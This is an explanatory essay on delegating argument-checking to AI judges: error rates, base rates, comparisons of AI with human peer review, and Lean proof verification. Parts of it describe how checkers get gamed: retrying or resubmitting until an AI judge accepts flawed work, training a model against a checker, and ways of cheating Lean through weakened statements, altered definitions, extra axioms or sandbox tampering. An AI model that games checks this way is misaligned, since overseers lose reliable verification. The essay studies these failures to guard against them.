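# Which reasoning can be delegated to AI checkers, and where human judgement is still needed

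## What checking an argument involves, and why a judgement might have to stay human

Checking an argument means deciding whether its reasoning and evidence support its conclusion. Referees do this for mathematical proofs and scientific papers, opposing lawyers for legal briefs, programmers for one another's code, and civil servants for policy memos to ministers. Until recently, the software that helped was specialised, such as compilers or proof assistants like Lean, which mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept ordinary prose, so people now paste in a whole document and ask whether its argument is sound. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI systems.

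Whether it is wise to delegate checking an argument to an AI depends on which part is delegated and why a person was doing it.

### The checks that one short memo needs

Suppose an official in a city transport department writes a one-page memo. The city has 40,000 residents aged 12 to 17. Researchers who evaluated a scheme elsewhere found that free travel led each teenager to take 30 more bus trips a year. That makes 1.2 million extra trips, so at an extra running cost of 50 cents per trip, the scheme would cost $600,000 a year. The official recommends that the council make buses free for teenagers.

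A reader who wants to know whether to trust the recommendation has at least five things to check:

- Does each step follow? The multiplication is right. But getting from "it costs 600,000 dollars" to "the council should do it" takes a further premise about what the money buys, and the official never wrote one down.
- Do the sources say what the author claims? Perhaps the researchers counted 30 extra trips per pass holder, and only half the teenagers took a pass. Then the number of extra trips is half what the official thinks.
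- Is the question the right one? The council may have asked how to get more pupils to school on time. In that case the rival to beat is a more frequent morning bus, which the official never considered.
- Is anything important missing? Teenagers already ride the buses, and they pay. If each of them takes 100 trips a year at a dollar a trip, the city gives up 4 million dollars in fares, and the real cost is more than seven times the stated one.
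- Is the weighing of interests acceptable? The same money could go to night-shift workers or pensioners, and somebody has to decide whose trips matter more.

The memo's argument fails because it leaves out the fares, and nothing in the text reveals the omission. Every sentence in the memo could be true, so a reviewer who redid the arithmetic and looked up the evaluation would approve it in good faith.

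Before starting any of these checks, a reviewer has to sort the statements by kind. Naito compares the reader of a thermometer, who knows in advance that the reading is a temperature, with the reader of AI-generated text, who must first work out what kind of statement each passage is. Facts are checked for truth, inferences for plausibility, calculations for correctness and opinions for justification. The same applies to the bus memo, whoever wrote it. The 50 cents might come from the department's accounts or be the official's guess, and a reviewer should treat the two differently.

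So checking a memo involves several jobs, and an AI system could be fit for some and unfit for others. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that authors will soon publish documents with a checklist on top, each box ticked by several language models. His sample boxes are that the factual claims are accurate, the text is logically consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. None of these checks would have caught the problem with the fares. The closest of his other examples is a check that an insurance claimant has answered all the relevant questions, which works because the insurer has a list of them.

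### Errors, answer keys and delegation without loss

A checker is a person or system that reads a piece of reasoning and accepts it, rejects it or lists its errors. A language model that checks reasoning and gives a verdict or a mark is called an AI judge. Checkers can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is accepting reasoning that contains an error serious enough to invalidate it, as the reviewer of the bus memo did. A false rejection is rejecting sound reasoning. A checker can easily avoid one kind of mistake if it ignores the other. For example, a checker that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, but it is useless because it also rejects all sound reasoning.

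Counting these errors requires an answer key, a standard of correctness that is independent of the checker. The key is arithmetic for the memo's multiplication, and the text of the evaluation for the claim about the evaluation. Nobody has an answer key for the question of whose trips matter more.

Delegation without loss means replacing human review with an AI checker that produces no more false acceptances and no more false rejections than competent human review. Suppose the department's own reviewers pass 30 of every 100 seriously flawed memos and reject 10 of every 100 sound ones, while an AI checker passes only 20 of the flawed ones but rejects 25 of the sound ones. The department might still prefer the checker, but this would not be delegation without loss, because more sound memos would be rejected and rewritten unnecessarily.

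Researchers who use language models to label data have formalised a similar idea. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a pass-or-fail statistical test of whether a model may replace human annotators, and Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended it in *AltRA-Test* to cases where different people labelled different items. They take items that several people have labelled, replace one person's label on each item with the model's, and compare agreement within the mixed group with agreement among the people alone. The model passes if the data rule out a loss of agreement larger than a set margin, which by default allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. Under the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings.

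This procedure measures agreement, which is sensible when, as Omar and colleagues put it, human judgement defines the correct label. It would be the wrong test for the bus memo, because if every human reader overlooked the lost fares, a model that spotted them would lower the panel's agreement and so score worse.

### Three reasons for keeping a person

The simplest reason to keep a human reviewer is that present AI systems miss errors that people catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to panels of three people and to language models. On 12.7 per cent of the questions the panel was right and the model Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5 per cent the reverse was true. The researchers picked tasks that models find hard, so these shares don't apply to memos or proofs in general, but they do show that removing either the people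 or the model can lose correct answers. This reason for human review holds only while models miss errors that people catch. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected the argument from machine error to weaken as the technology improved, and looked for a more lasting one.

Another reason a judgement might have to stay human is that for some judgements there is no answer key, so nobody can show that a checker is reliable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined the usual way of validating an AI judge, in which several people rate each item, developers merge the ratings into one "gold label", and the judge scores well if it matches. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, for example, since that may depend on the culture it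 comes from. If a rater finds both answers defensible but has to pick one, the label doesn't record their doubt. In an experiment on toxicity ratings, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that accounted for this doubt.

Sometimes the standard is what a particular person meant. Whether the bus memo answers the council's question depends on what the council wanted to know. An AI checker could read the minutes and guess, perhaps very well, but the councillors' own answer determines whether the guess is right.

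A judgement is irreducible if a person must make it however skilled the checker becomes. Lacking an answer key often doesn't make a judgement irreducible. Without a key, nobody can demonstrate that human reviewers are reliable either. Some keys become available later, as when the city can count the trips a year into the scheme. People can build others. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of code, which is tedious to check by reading but quick to check once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage. Where the standard is someone's intention, the checker can ask that person. The councillors then have to answer the question themselves, which might take them a minute, but the rest of the review can be delegated. The hard cases are those where the people who would write the key disagree for good reasons, or don't know what they want until they have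 read the argument.

The last reason a judgement might have to stay human is that some decisions need a person who has the authority to make them and answers for them afterwards, however skilled the AI checker is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Delegation without loss is narrower because it concerns only the reading, so a council can let an AI system check the memo and still vote on the decision itself.

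Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make the most ambitious case for a human-only judgement, in the context of criminal trials. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be liable to be judged in their turn, as a juror could one day be a defendant. They call this role-reversibility, and conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which they say cannot be automated even in principle.

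One can accept role-reversibility as an ideal and still reject the conclusion that judges must be human. If it matters because of what it secures, such as decent treatment of the accused, then a court of machines that secured the same things by other means would serve the same purpose. Accuracy studies will not settle this dispute, because it is about what the requirement is for. The case for role-reversibility also seems to weaken quickly outside the courtroom. It applies somewhat to a council vote and hardly at all to a lemma in a proof.

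Human sign-off can also fail to provide real accountability. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Naito points out that such rules are written on the assumption that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve. He objects to the suggestion that AI can simply verify AI, because a fallible verifier itself needs verifying, and an official who relies on it certifies something that no person has reviewed. He has a point, though officials also rely on colleagues who get tired and make mistakes. A person who signs without time to read becomes what Naito, borrowing from Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without having had any control.

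### The comparison with real human review

The obvious objection to keeping a human judge is that people are unreliable too. Coglianese and Lai (2022) make this argument about government decisions in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. They argue that officials should decide case by case whether a digital algorithm would demonstrably improve on the "human algorithms" already in place, rather than expect it to be perfect.

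Existing human review is often poor. Naito cites research showing that patent examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. He also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, which peer reviewers had let through. Most memos are never reviewed by a careful expert with plenty of time, so a defence of human review that assumes one doesn't describe the review they get.

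Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this line of thought the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. Naito objects on different grounds, arguing that where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what counts. If the error rate halves while the number of documents triples, the number of failures rises by 50%.

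Coglianese and Lai still seem right about the many checks where somebody can count the errors that humans and AI make. Those counts should decide who does the checking, not an abstract appeal to human judgement. But their comparison requires an answer key. It also doesn't apply to a judgement that belongs to a person because it requires authority, since scoring better would not give an AI that authority.

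### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for AI checkers, and for people supervising AI, rests on the assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. The standard example is sudoku. Filling in a grid can take an hour, but checking it only requires confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. The checker knows all the tests beforehand, everything needed is on the page, and a grid that passes every test is correct.

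Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed answers are easy to verify. *The P vs NP problem*, an introduction to the subject, explains that nobody knows whether all of these problems are also easy to solve. Because NP includes only problems with easily verified answers, it offers no evidence about how hard verification is for other problems. Outside NP, checking something can be harder than producing it. For example, anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

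Some everyday tasks are easier to check than to do, but others take as much work to check, or more. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Finding out whether people benefit from eating only bison and broccoli takes years, though proposing the diet takes a second.

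*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics teaching, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. In a bounded check, a student can substitute a proposed solution back into an equation and see whether it balances, even if that student could never have found the solution. Unbounded checks, such as deciding whether a growth process calls for an exponential or a logistic model, or whether a step in a proof is valid and not merely plausible, have no such test. They take roughly the competence needed to do the work, and sometimes more. The same piece of work can need both kinds of check. According to Cunningham, verifying that code passes a specific test takes little effort, but verifying that it fulfils its specification takes much more.

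Checking is also harder when the author has an interest in getting past the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a good verifier as one that is sound, needs few resources and is robust against a generator trained to exploit it. It finds such verifiers only in formal settings: proof-assistant kernels, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges both stop being robust once the pressure to exploit them is high enough.

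*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives the optimists some evidence from hard mathematics. It had three models mark their own solutions step by step, and the share of steps they marked accurately, as judged by human annotators, was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But a model that approved every step would be accurate on exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything, not that anyone can rely on them.

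A checker can verify the arithmetic in the bus memo as it would a sudoku, but it can't find the missing fares that way, because there is no list of possible omissions to work through. To find this one, it has to think about buses as a good writer of the memo would have. Once somebody has named the omission, though, anyone can confirm it by asking how many teenagers pay at present. A rejection with a stated reason therefore gives the reader something small and specific to check, whereas a reader told "no errors found" can rely only on the checker's record on other documents.

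## How to measure an AI checker before relying on it

Accuracy, the share of a checker's verdicts that are right, can be nearly useless as a measure, though developers often use it alone to sum up a checker's record. Suppose an AI system writes 200 candidate proofs, of which 20 are valid. A checker that rejects everything is right 180 times, an accuracy of 90 per cent, but never finds a valid proof. A second checker accepts 19 of the 20 valid proofs and rejects 58 per cent of the flawed ones. It is right about 123 times, an accuracy of 62 per cent, but it is the only one of the two that could be used to find valid proofs.

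The base rate, meaning the share of items that are sound, affects what accuracy measures. Accuracy mostly measures how readily a checker rejects items when nine in ten are flawed, and how readily it accepts them when nearly all are sound.

### Two error rates instead of one score

One fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound items accepted and the share of flawed items rejected. On this measure, the checker that rejects everything drops to 50 per cent, while the useful one scores 76.5 per cent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy to compare AI judges.

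But the average doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker tends to make. A checker that rejects 95 per cent of flawed proofs and accepts only 58 per cent of valid ones also scores 76.5. Of the 200 proofs, it would accept about 21, more than half of them valid, and reject eight valid ones. The checker in the first example would accept 95 and reject only one valid proof. A mathematician looking for a rare discovery would prefer that checker, while someone who planned to use the accepted proofs without reading them would prefer the stricter one. So a reader needs both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate.

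Papers differ on which error they call a false negative. If "valid" is the positive class, a false negative is a valid proof that the checker rejected. In Naik and colleagues' paper, it is a flawed proof that the checker accepted. A "low false negative rate" can therefore mean either that a checker rarely rejects valid proofs or that it rarely accepts flawed ones.

Both rates also depend on the prompt. Naik and colleagues gave the same models three prompts. The prompt that required strict step-by-step marking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it did so by making them reject many correct proofs, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 per cent. A catch rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt. If a vendor quotes the catch rate from a strict prompt and the false-rejection rate from a lenient one, the two figures don't describe the same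 checker.

### How much reading a checker saves

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, combine the two rates into something an organisation can budget for, the number of items a person must read for each sound item that the checker keeps:

readings per sound item kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

- p is the share of sound items among everything submitted.
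- TNR, the true negative rate, is the catch rate, the share of flawed items that the checker rejects.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of sound items that the checker rejects.

The 1 represents the sound item itself, and the fraction is the number of flawed items accepted for each sound one. The numerator is the share of the pile that is flawed and accepted, and the denominator is the share that is sound and accepted.

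Nie and colleagues tested checkers on solutions to research-level mathematics problems, capping false rejections at 5 per cent. When they asked a model 16 times whether each solution was valid and counted the votes, it caught 35.9 per cent of the flawed ones. It caught 58.0 per cent when it first proposed specific errors and then checked each one. They deliberately chose a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker, so neither figure shows what the best current models can do.

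Both methods keep 19 of the 20 valid proofs in the pile of 200. The method that catches 58.0 per cent of flawed proofs lets through about 76 of the 180, so a person reads 95 proofs to find the 19 valid ones, or about 5.0 per valid proof. The method that catches 35.9 per cent lets through about 115, so the person reads about 7.1 per valid proof. Without a checker, the person would read ten per valid proof.

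So the better method halves the reading. But only 19 of the 95 accepted proofs are valid, about one in five. The same checker can therefore be well worth using as a filter, even though it is far too unreliable to replace the reader.

The base rate matters as much as the checker does. This table applies the formula to three piles, with 5 per cent false rejection throughout:

| Sound items in the pile | Readings per sound item, no checker | With a 35.9% catch rate | With a 58.0% catch rate | Accepted items that are sound, at 58.0% |
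|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 69% |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 1% | 100 | 67.8 | 44.8 | 2% |

Test sets tend to fall near the top of the table. Of the 94 research-level solutions that Nie and colleagues used, 35 were valid. If a developer reports the share of accepted items that were sound in such a set, that figure will be too high for a user with a much smaller share of valid items, even if both error rates stay the same. The error rates may also differ, since flawed work among the user's items could be subtler.

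The formula ignores sound items that the checker rejected. A checker that accepted only one of 20 valid proofs, and no flawed ones, would get a perfect score of 1 despite losing the other 19. This is why Nie and colleagues cap false rejections before they minimise reading. The formula also counts items rather than hours, and a flawed proof that gets past a checker probably takes longer than average to refute.

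Small samples are another weakness. With 35 valid solutions, a 5 per cent cap on false rejections allows the checker to reject at most one. A checker that rejects one in 35 could still have a long-run false-rejection rate of 15 per cent. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a checker accepts fewer than 1 per cent of flawed items, an evaluator would need to test it on about 300 flawed items and see it accept none.

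Nie and colleagues chose their thresholds, the number of "reject" votes at which a solution fails, using the same solutions they were testing. This makes any method look better than it is, and they ran a separate check on competition proofs to measure the effect. When they set the threshold on 100 other valid proofs, the catch rate of plain voting fell from 38.4 per cent to zero. The model had unanimously rejected at least two of those 100 proofs, so the only threshold safe enough was one that rejected nothing. The method that checks specific errors still had a catch rate of 77.6 per cent.

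### Retrying until the checker accepts

So far, the set of attempts has been fixed. Many AI systems instead generate an attempt, submit it to a checker and try again if it fails. People use this method when success is rare, so these cases belong at the bottom of the table.

If only one attempt in a hundred at a problem is valid, the checker with a 58 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent false rejection rate will accept mostly flawed attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 95 of the 100 valid ones and 4,158 of the 9,900 flawed ones, so about 2 per cent of accepted attempts are right. A system that keeps trying until the checker accepts an attempt will stop after two or three tries on average and report success. For even half of the accepted attempts to be right, the catch rate would have to be about 99 per cent.

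A bigger computing budget allows more attempts, which makes it more likely that the checker will accept one but not that the accepted one is right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, where the checkers were unit tests, short programs that run the code on sample inputs. Tests that cover too few cases pass some wrong programs, which limits accuracy however many retries are allowed. When the researchers counted the harm done by wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

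An author can also exploit a checker by resubmitting the same proof unchanged, because AI judges don't always give the same verdict twice. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof. On one set of olympiad-level proofs, the small model Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times for only 76.8 per cent of the proofs. If a checker rejects a particular flawed proof nine times in ten, an author who submits it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

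### Using the verdict as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many attempts and rewards the ones the checker accepts, which makes similar attempts more likely. With the numbers above, about 98 per cent of the first rewards go to flawed work.

Whether training recovers from this depends on why the checker misses errors. In a simplified example, each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to the rewards they earned. If misses are random, every flawed attempt has the same 42 per cent chance of getting through. Valid attempts then earn rewards more than twice as often as flawed ones, and their share grows from 1 per cent to over a third after five rounds. If the checker instead always catches some kinds of flaw and never catches others, one round removes the kinds it catches, and about 98 per cent of the remaining attempts contain flaws it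 never catches. The checker then catches none of this model's flawed attempts, although its published catch rate is still 58 per cent.

Real checkers lie somewhere between these extremes, but Nie and colleagues' voting results suggest that many of the misses are systematic. More votes would expose random misses, yet going from 16 votes to 64 did not raise the catch rate on the research-level solutions. So a catch rate measured before training, or on another model's mistakes, is a poor guide to how the checker will do on the work of a model trained to pass it.

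### Traps in comparing AI review with human review

Showing that an AI checker does the job as well as a human reviewer requires measuring how well human reviewers perform too. Published comparisons most often go wrong in measuring the humans.

A much-used figure for how many errors human reviewers catch comes from a 2008 study of peer review. Researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers on clinical trials and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers at 607. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. In 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 language models. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali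 być potrzebni?*, a Polish press account of the preprint, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the errors, against 27 per cent for the human reviewers.

The 27 per cent is a poor estimate of what people can find. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and one who spots a fatal flaw can reasonably recommend rejection and stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because the model keeps looking. Some of the trial standards that a 2026 model has learned were also not yet in common use in 2008. A fairer test would give today's reviewers the same instructions as the models, or compare how many of the altered papers each side rejects.

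The models' 96 per cent is harder to dismiss. In case the models had memorised the old papers, Rust's team repeated the test without internet access on 58 trials published in 2026, and the top score was 99 per cent. But both tests used planted errors. Researchers who plant errors know the right answers, but they also choose what kind of error the test contains. A planted error such as an altered randomisation procedure breaks a known rule in a field with rigid rules, while an author's own mistake may run consistently through the whole paper or be an omission, like the missing fares in the bus memo.

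The models also reported faults in 14 to 29 per cent of unaltered papers. Suppose one paper in a hundred has a serious error, and a checker catches 96 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on 14 per cent of the rest. Only about one alarm in 15 would then be true, because serious errors are so rare. Some of the reported faults in unaltered papers may have been real, though, since nobody had certified those papers as sound.

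Researchers can instead test a checker on natural errors, but the answer key is then less reliable. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on withdrawn papers, which limits the test to errors bad enough for somebody to notice. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes using a checker built on GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective mistakes. People can count how many of the checker's flags are right, but they can't calculate what share of the mistakes it caught, because nobody knows how many the papers contain.

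Even expert labels can be wrong. Nie and colleagues rechecked the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, which specialists had labelled step by step, and found errors in five of the 42 marked valid. A perfect checker would have rejected those five, and under the original labels its false-rejection rate would have been 12 per cent.

A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Naik and colleagues compared the errors that two small models reported in flawed proofs with the errors already marked in those proofs, and about 15 per cent didn't match. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by testing whether a model can identify and locate the error in a scientific paper.

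#### Scoring the AI against what people happened to say

Some comparisons make AI look worse than it is. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested three AI review products on changes to instruction files, the plain-language rules that steer coding agents. The products found between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that valid findings outside that list earned no credit, and they leave it to later work to determine how many of the AI findings were right. They also ran each product only once.

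A score that measures how many of a human reviewer's points an AI checker recovers needs a second human for comparison. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for scientific papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer recovered only 25.8 per cent of the first one's points, and an AI reviewer recovered 27.1 per cent, so a competent person would also score badly against someone else's list. The score would also have ignored about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, because they had no human counterpart.

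Still, 3.9 per cent is far below 25.8 per cent. Although the tasks differ and Yang and colleagues used a strict rule for counting matches, their result probably reflects a real weakness in reviewing instruction files, but a smaller one than one would conclude from the headline figure.

Kim and colleagues' own comparison is biased in the other direction, towards the AI reviewers. On a combined measure of whether each point was correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, compared with 48.2 for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the researchers allowed the AI reviewers at most five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out the weak ones, so some of the AI's lead may come from the limit.

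Agreement with the final decision to accept or reject a paper is a worse test than either. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI that agreed with one committee only as often as the other committee did would therefore look like a failure.

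#### Letting an AI judge the contest

Gary King and Steven Worthington run a service at Harvard University that pays academics to review draft papers. They compared 134 of its human reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time.

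King had expected to find good reasons for keeping human reviewers, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result. The editors' preference is strong, but it rests on ten pairs. The gap between their 87 per cent and the AI judge's 100 per cent is a reason not to take the judge's unanimity at face value. An AI judge may share blind spots with the AI reviewer even when they come from different companies. More importantly, both the editors and the AI judge were rating the quality of reviews. A clear, thorough and well-organised review can still wrongly report a mistake in a sound paper, and a preference score would not reveal it.

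#### Old models and old people

Test results also go out of date, and failures do so faster than successes. The best model in Zhang and Abernethy's original test was OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI has since replaced, so what it missed is poor evidence of what current models would miss. Successes are somewhat more likely to hold for newer models, but a new model may be stricter or more lenient under the same prompt, so its false-rejection rate needs measuring again. The human results used for comparison can also be out of date, as when Rust's team compared 2026 models with reviewers from 2008.

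### A checklist for claims about AI and human review

- Look for the catch rate and the false-rejection rate from the same run, with the same prompt. If the claim gives only accuracy or only one of the two, work out what a checker that rejects everything, or accepts everything, would have scored.
- Put your own base rate into the formula. If you don't know it, have a person read a random sample of the pile.
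- Count the flawed and the sound items separately. A test with 1,000 flawed items and 20 sound ones can't support a claim about false rejections.
- Find out who set the threshold, and on which items.
- Ask where the errors came from. Planted ones show whether a checker finds that kind of error, and natural ones usually leave out whatever nobody has noticed yet.
- Compare the instructions, the time and the tools that the people and the AI had. If only the AI had orders to list everything, the comparison favours the AI.
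- If the key is a list of human comments, look for the score of a second human and for what happened to correct findings outside the list. Without these, the comparison favours people.
- See who decided that a finding was correct. If it was another AI, look for a human check on a random sample, and for how often the two disagreed.
- Check the model's version and the year of the human reviews.
- Ask whether the author of the work could retry, or had trained against this checker. If so, only a new test on that author's accepted work will do.

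## Formal proofs: what the proof assistant settles and what people still read

An AI system that keeps resubmitting work to an AI judge will eventually get a flawed proof accepted. Proof assistants are the main exception among checkers. Even if a model submits ten thousand attempts to Lean, any proof Lean accepts is almost certainly a valid proof of the formal statement in the file. But Lean can't check whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to read the statement.

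### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement, the definitions of the terms in it, and a proof. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The proof may use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Authors usually write the proof as a series of short commands, such as "use induction on n", which Lean expands into explicit logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance ultimately depends on the kernel. So it doesn't matter if an unreliable AI system wrote the commands.

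Suppose somebody offers a prize for a Lean proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem. A cheat has several ways to try for the prize. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against them by comparing each submission with a trusted copy of the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe its guards:

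- The cheat might prove something easier, such as the same claim for numbers below a million. Comparator requires a proof of exactly the trusted statement.
- The cheat might redefine "prime" so that every positive whole number counts, which makes the claim trivial. Comparator requires every definition behind the statement to match the trusted version.
- The cheat might add the conjecture itself as an axiom. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
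- The cheat might interfere with the software so that the kernel never sees the proof. Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated sandbox and replays the whole proof through the kernel from scratch.

A Lean file with no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing step, could still contain an extra axiom or an altered definition, so the absence of "sorry" is not enough to verify a result. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) took that absence as a sign that every step was verified.

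Users of Comparator still have to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and the sandbox. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare and fairly easy to recognise. That seems reasonable for famous problems, where many experts will read an accepted proof. A false acceptance in an obscure lemma could go unnoticed for longer.

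### Proving the wrong statement

The trusted statement can be wrong. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. The formula (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5. A mistake like this can make a true conjecture false or a hard one trivial, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the altered statement.

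Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on the website erdosproblems.com. Problem #728 concerns factorials, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. With no limits on a and b, the question is trivial. If a equals n, both expressions become n! b!, so the gap is b, which can be any size. A Lean proof of this would be valid but worthless. A further condition is needed to exclude such answers, but the website's wording left Erdős's intention unclear.

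According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026 from Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. It solved one version of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had intended that version. Participants in the website's forum agreed to call it a partial result and identified the version they thought he meant. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof of that version. This proof shows that the gap can fall between any two chosen multiples of log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both well away from 0 and n.

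The forum's participants could not have used the kernel to determine which version counted, and they could not ask Erdős, who died in 1996. They decided by consensus, and only after seeing a proof.

Problem #741 depended on the meaning of "density", which measures what share of the whole numbers a set contains. As you count further, the share of even numbers approaches one half, and that limit is their density. Numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 11 per cent of the numbers up to 999 and 56 per cent of those up to 1,999, and their share keeps swinging between roughly these values forever. This set therefore has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9.

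George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on the problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the agent disproved the first part of it for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open. The answer therefore depends on which definition of density is used.

The same agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had formalised by then, and it resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved, and the website also marks #741 as solved. The other two remain open, because the agent resolved only some parts of one and a variant of the other. Anyone who counted accepted proofs would therefore have overestimated the number of solved problems. The difference isn't an error rate for translation into Lean, since the collection deliberately included parts and variants.

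### Checking the translation

Adamczewski and Bloom faced the same difficulty when they built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. They took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline translated the other 18 into Lean, and he checked each translation against the original.

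Some problems had to be reworded as well as translated. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but a question that asks for a number can't be proved or disproved. The benchmark therefore includes three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, says that its staff are not Lean experts, that the 18 translations may contain errors and that it is seeking further expert review. Bloom is very well qualified to judge what the problems mean, but spotting a trap like Lean's subtraction takes different expertise. He has studied the AI solutions to the five conjectures solved so far and written informal accounts of them. He would probably have noticed if a solution had exploited a mistranslation,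 but the 63 unsolved statements haven't been checked in this way.

AI tools such as FormalAlign, which scores how well a formal statement matches its informal source, can help with this check. Jiang and colleagues note that such a score may reduce the effort of review but doesn't establish that the two statements mean the same thing. Nor could a score have settled what Erdős meant in #728. To test FormalAlign, researchers could take a set of faithful statements and plant errors in some of them, for instance by swapping upper density for lower density. They could then measure what share of the altered statements it catches and what share of the faithful ones it wrongly rejects.

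Despite these difficulties, formal proofs greatly reduce how much people have to read. OpenAI's ten August results came with a 249-page manuscript, but someone who wants to know only what the Lean files prove can read just the formal statements and the definitions behind them, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

### When the paper and the code differ

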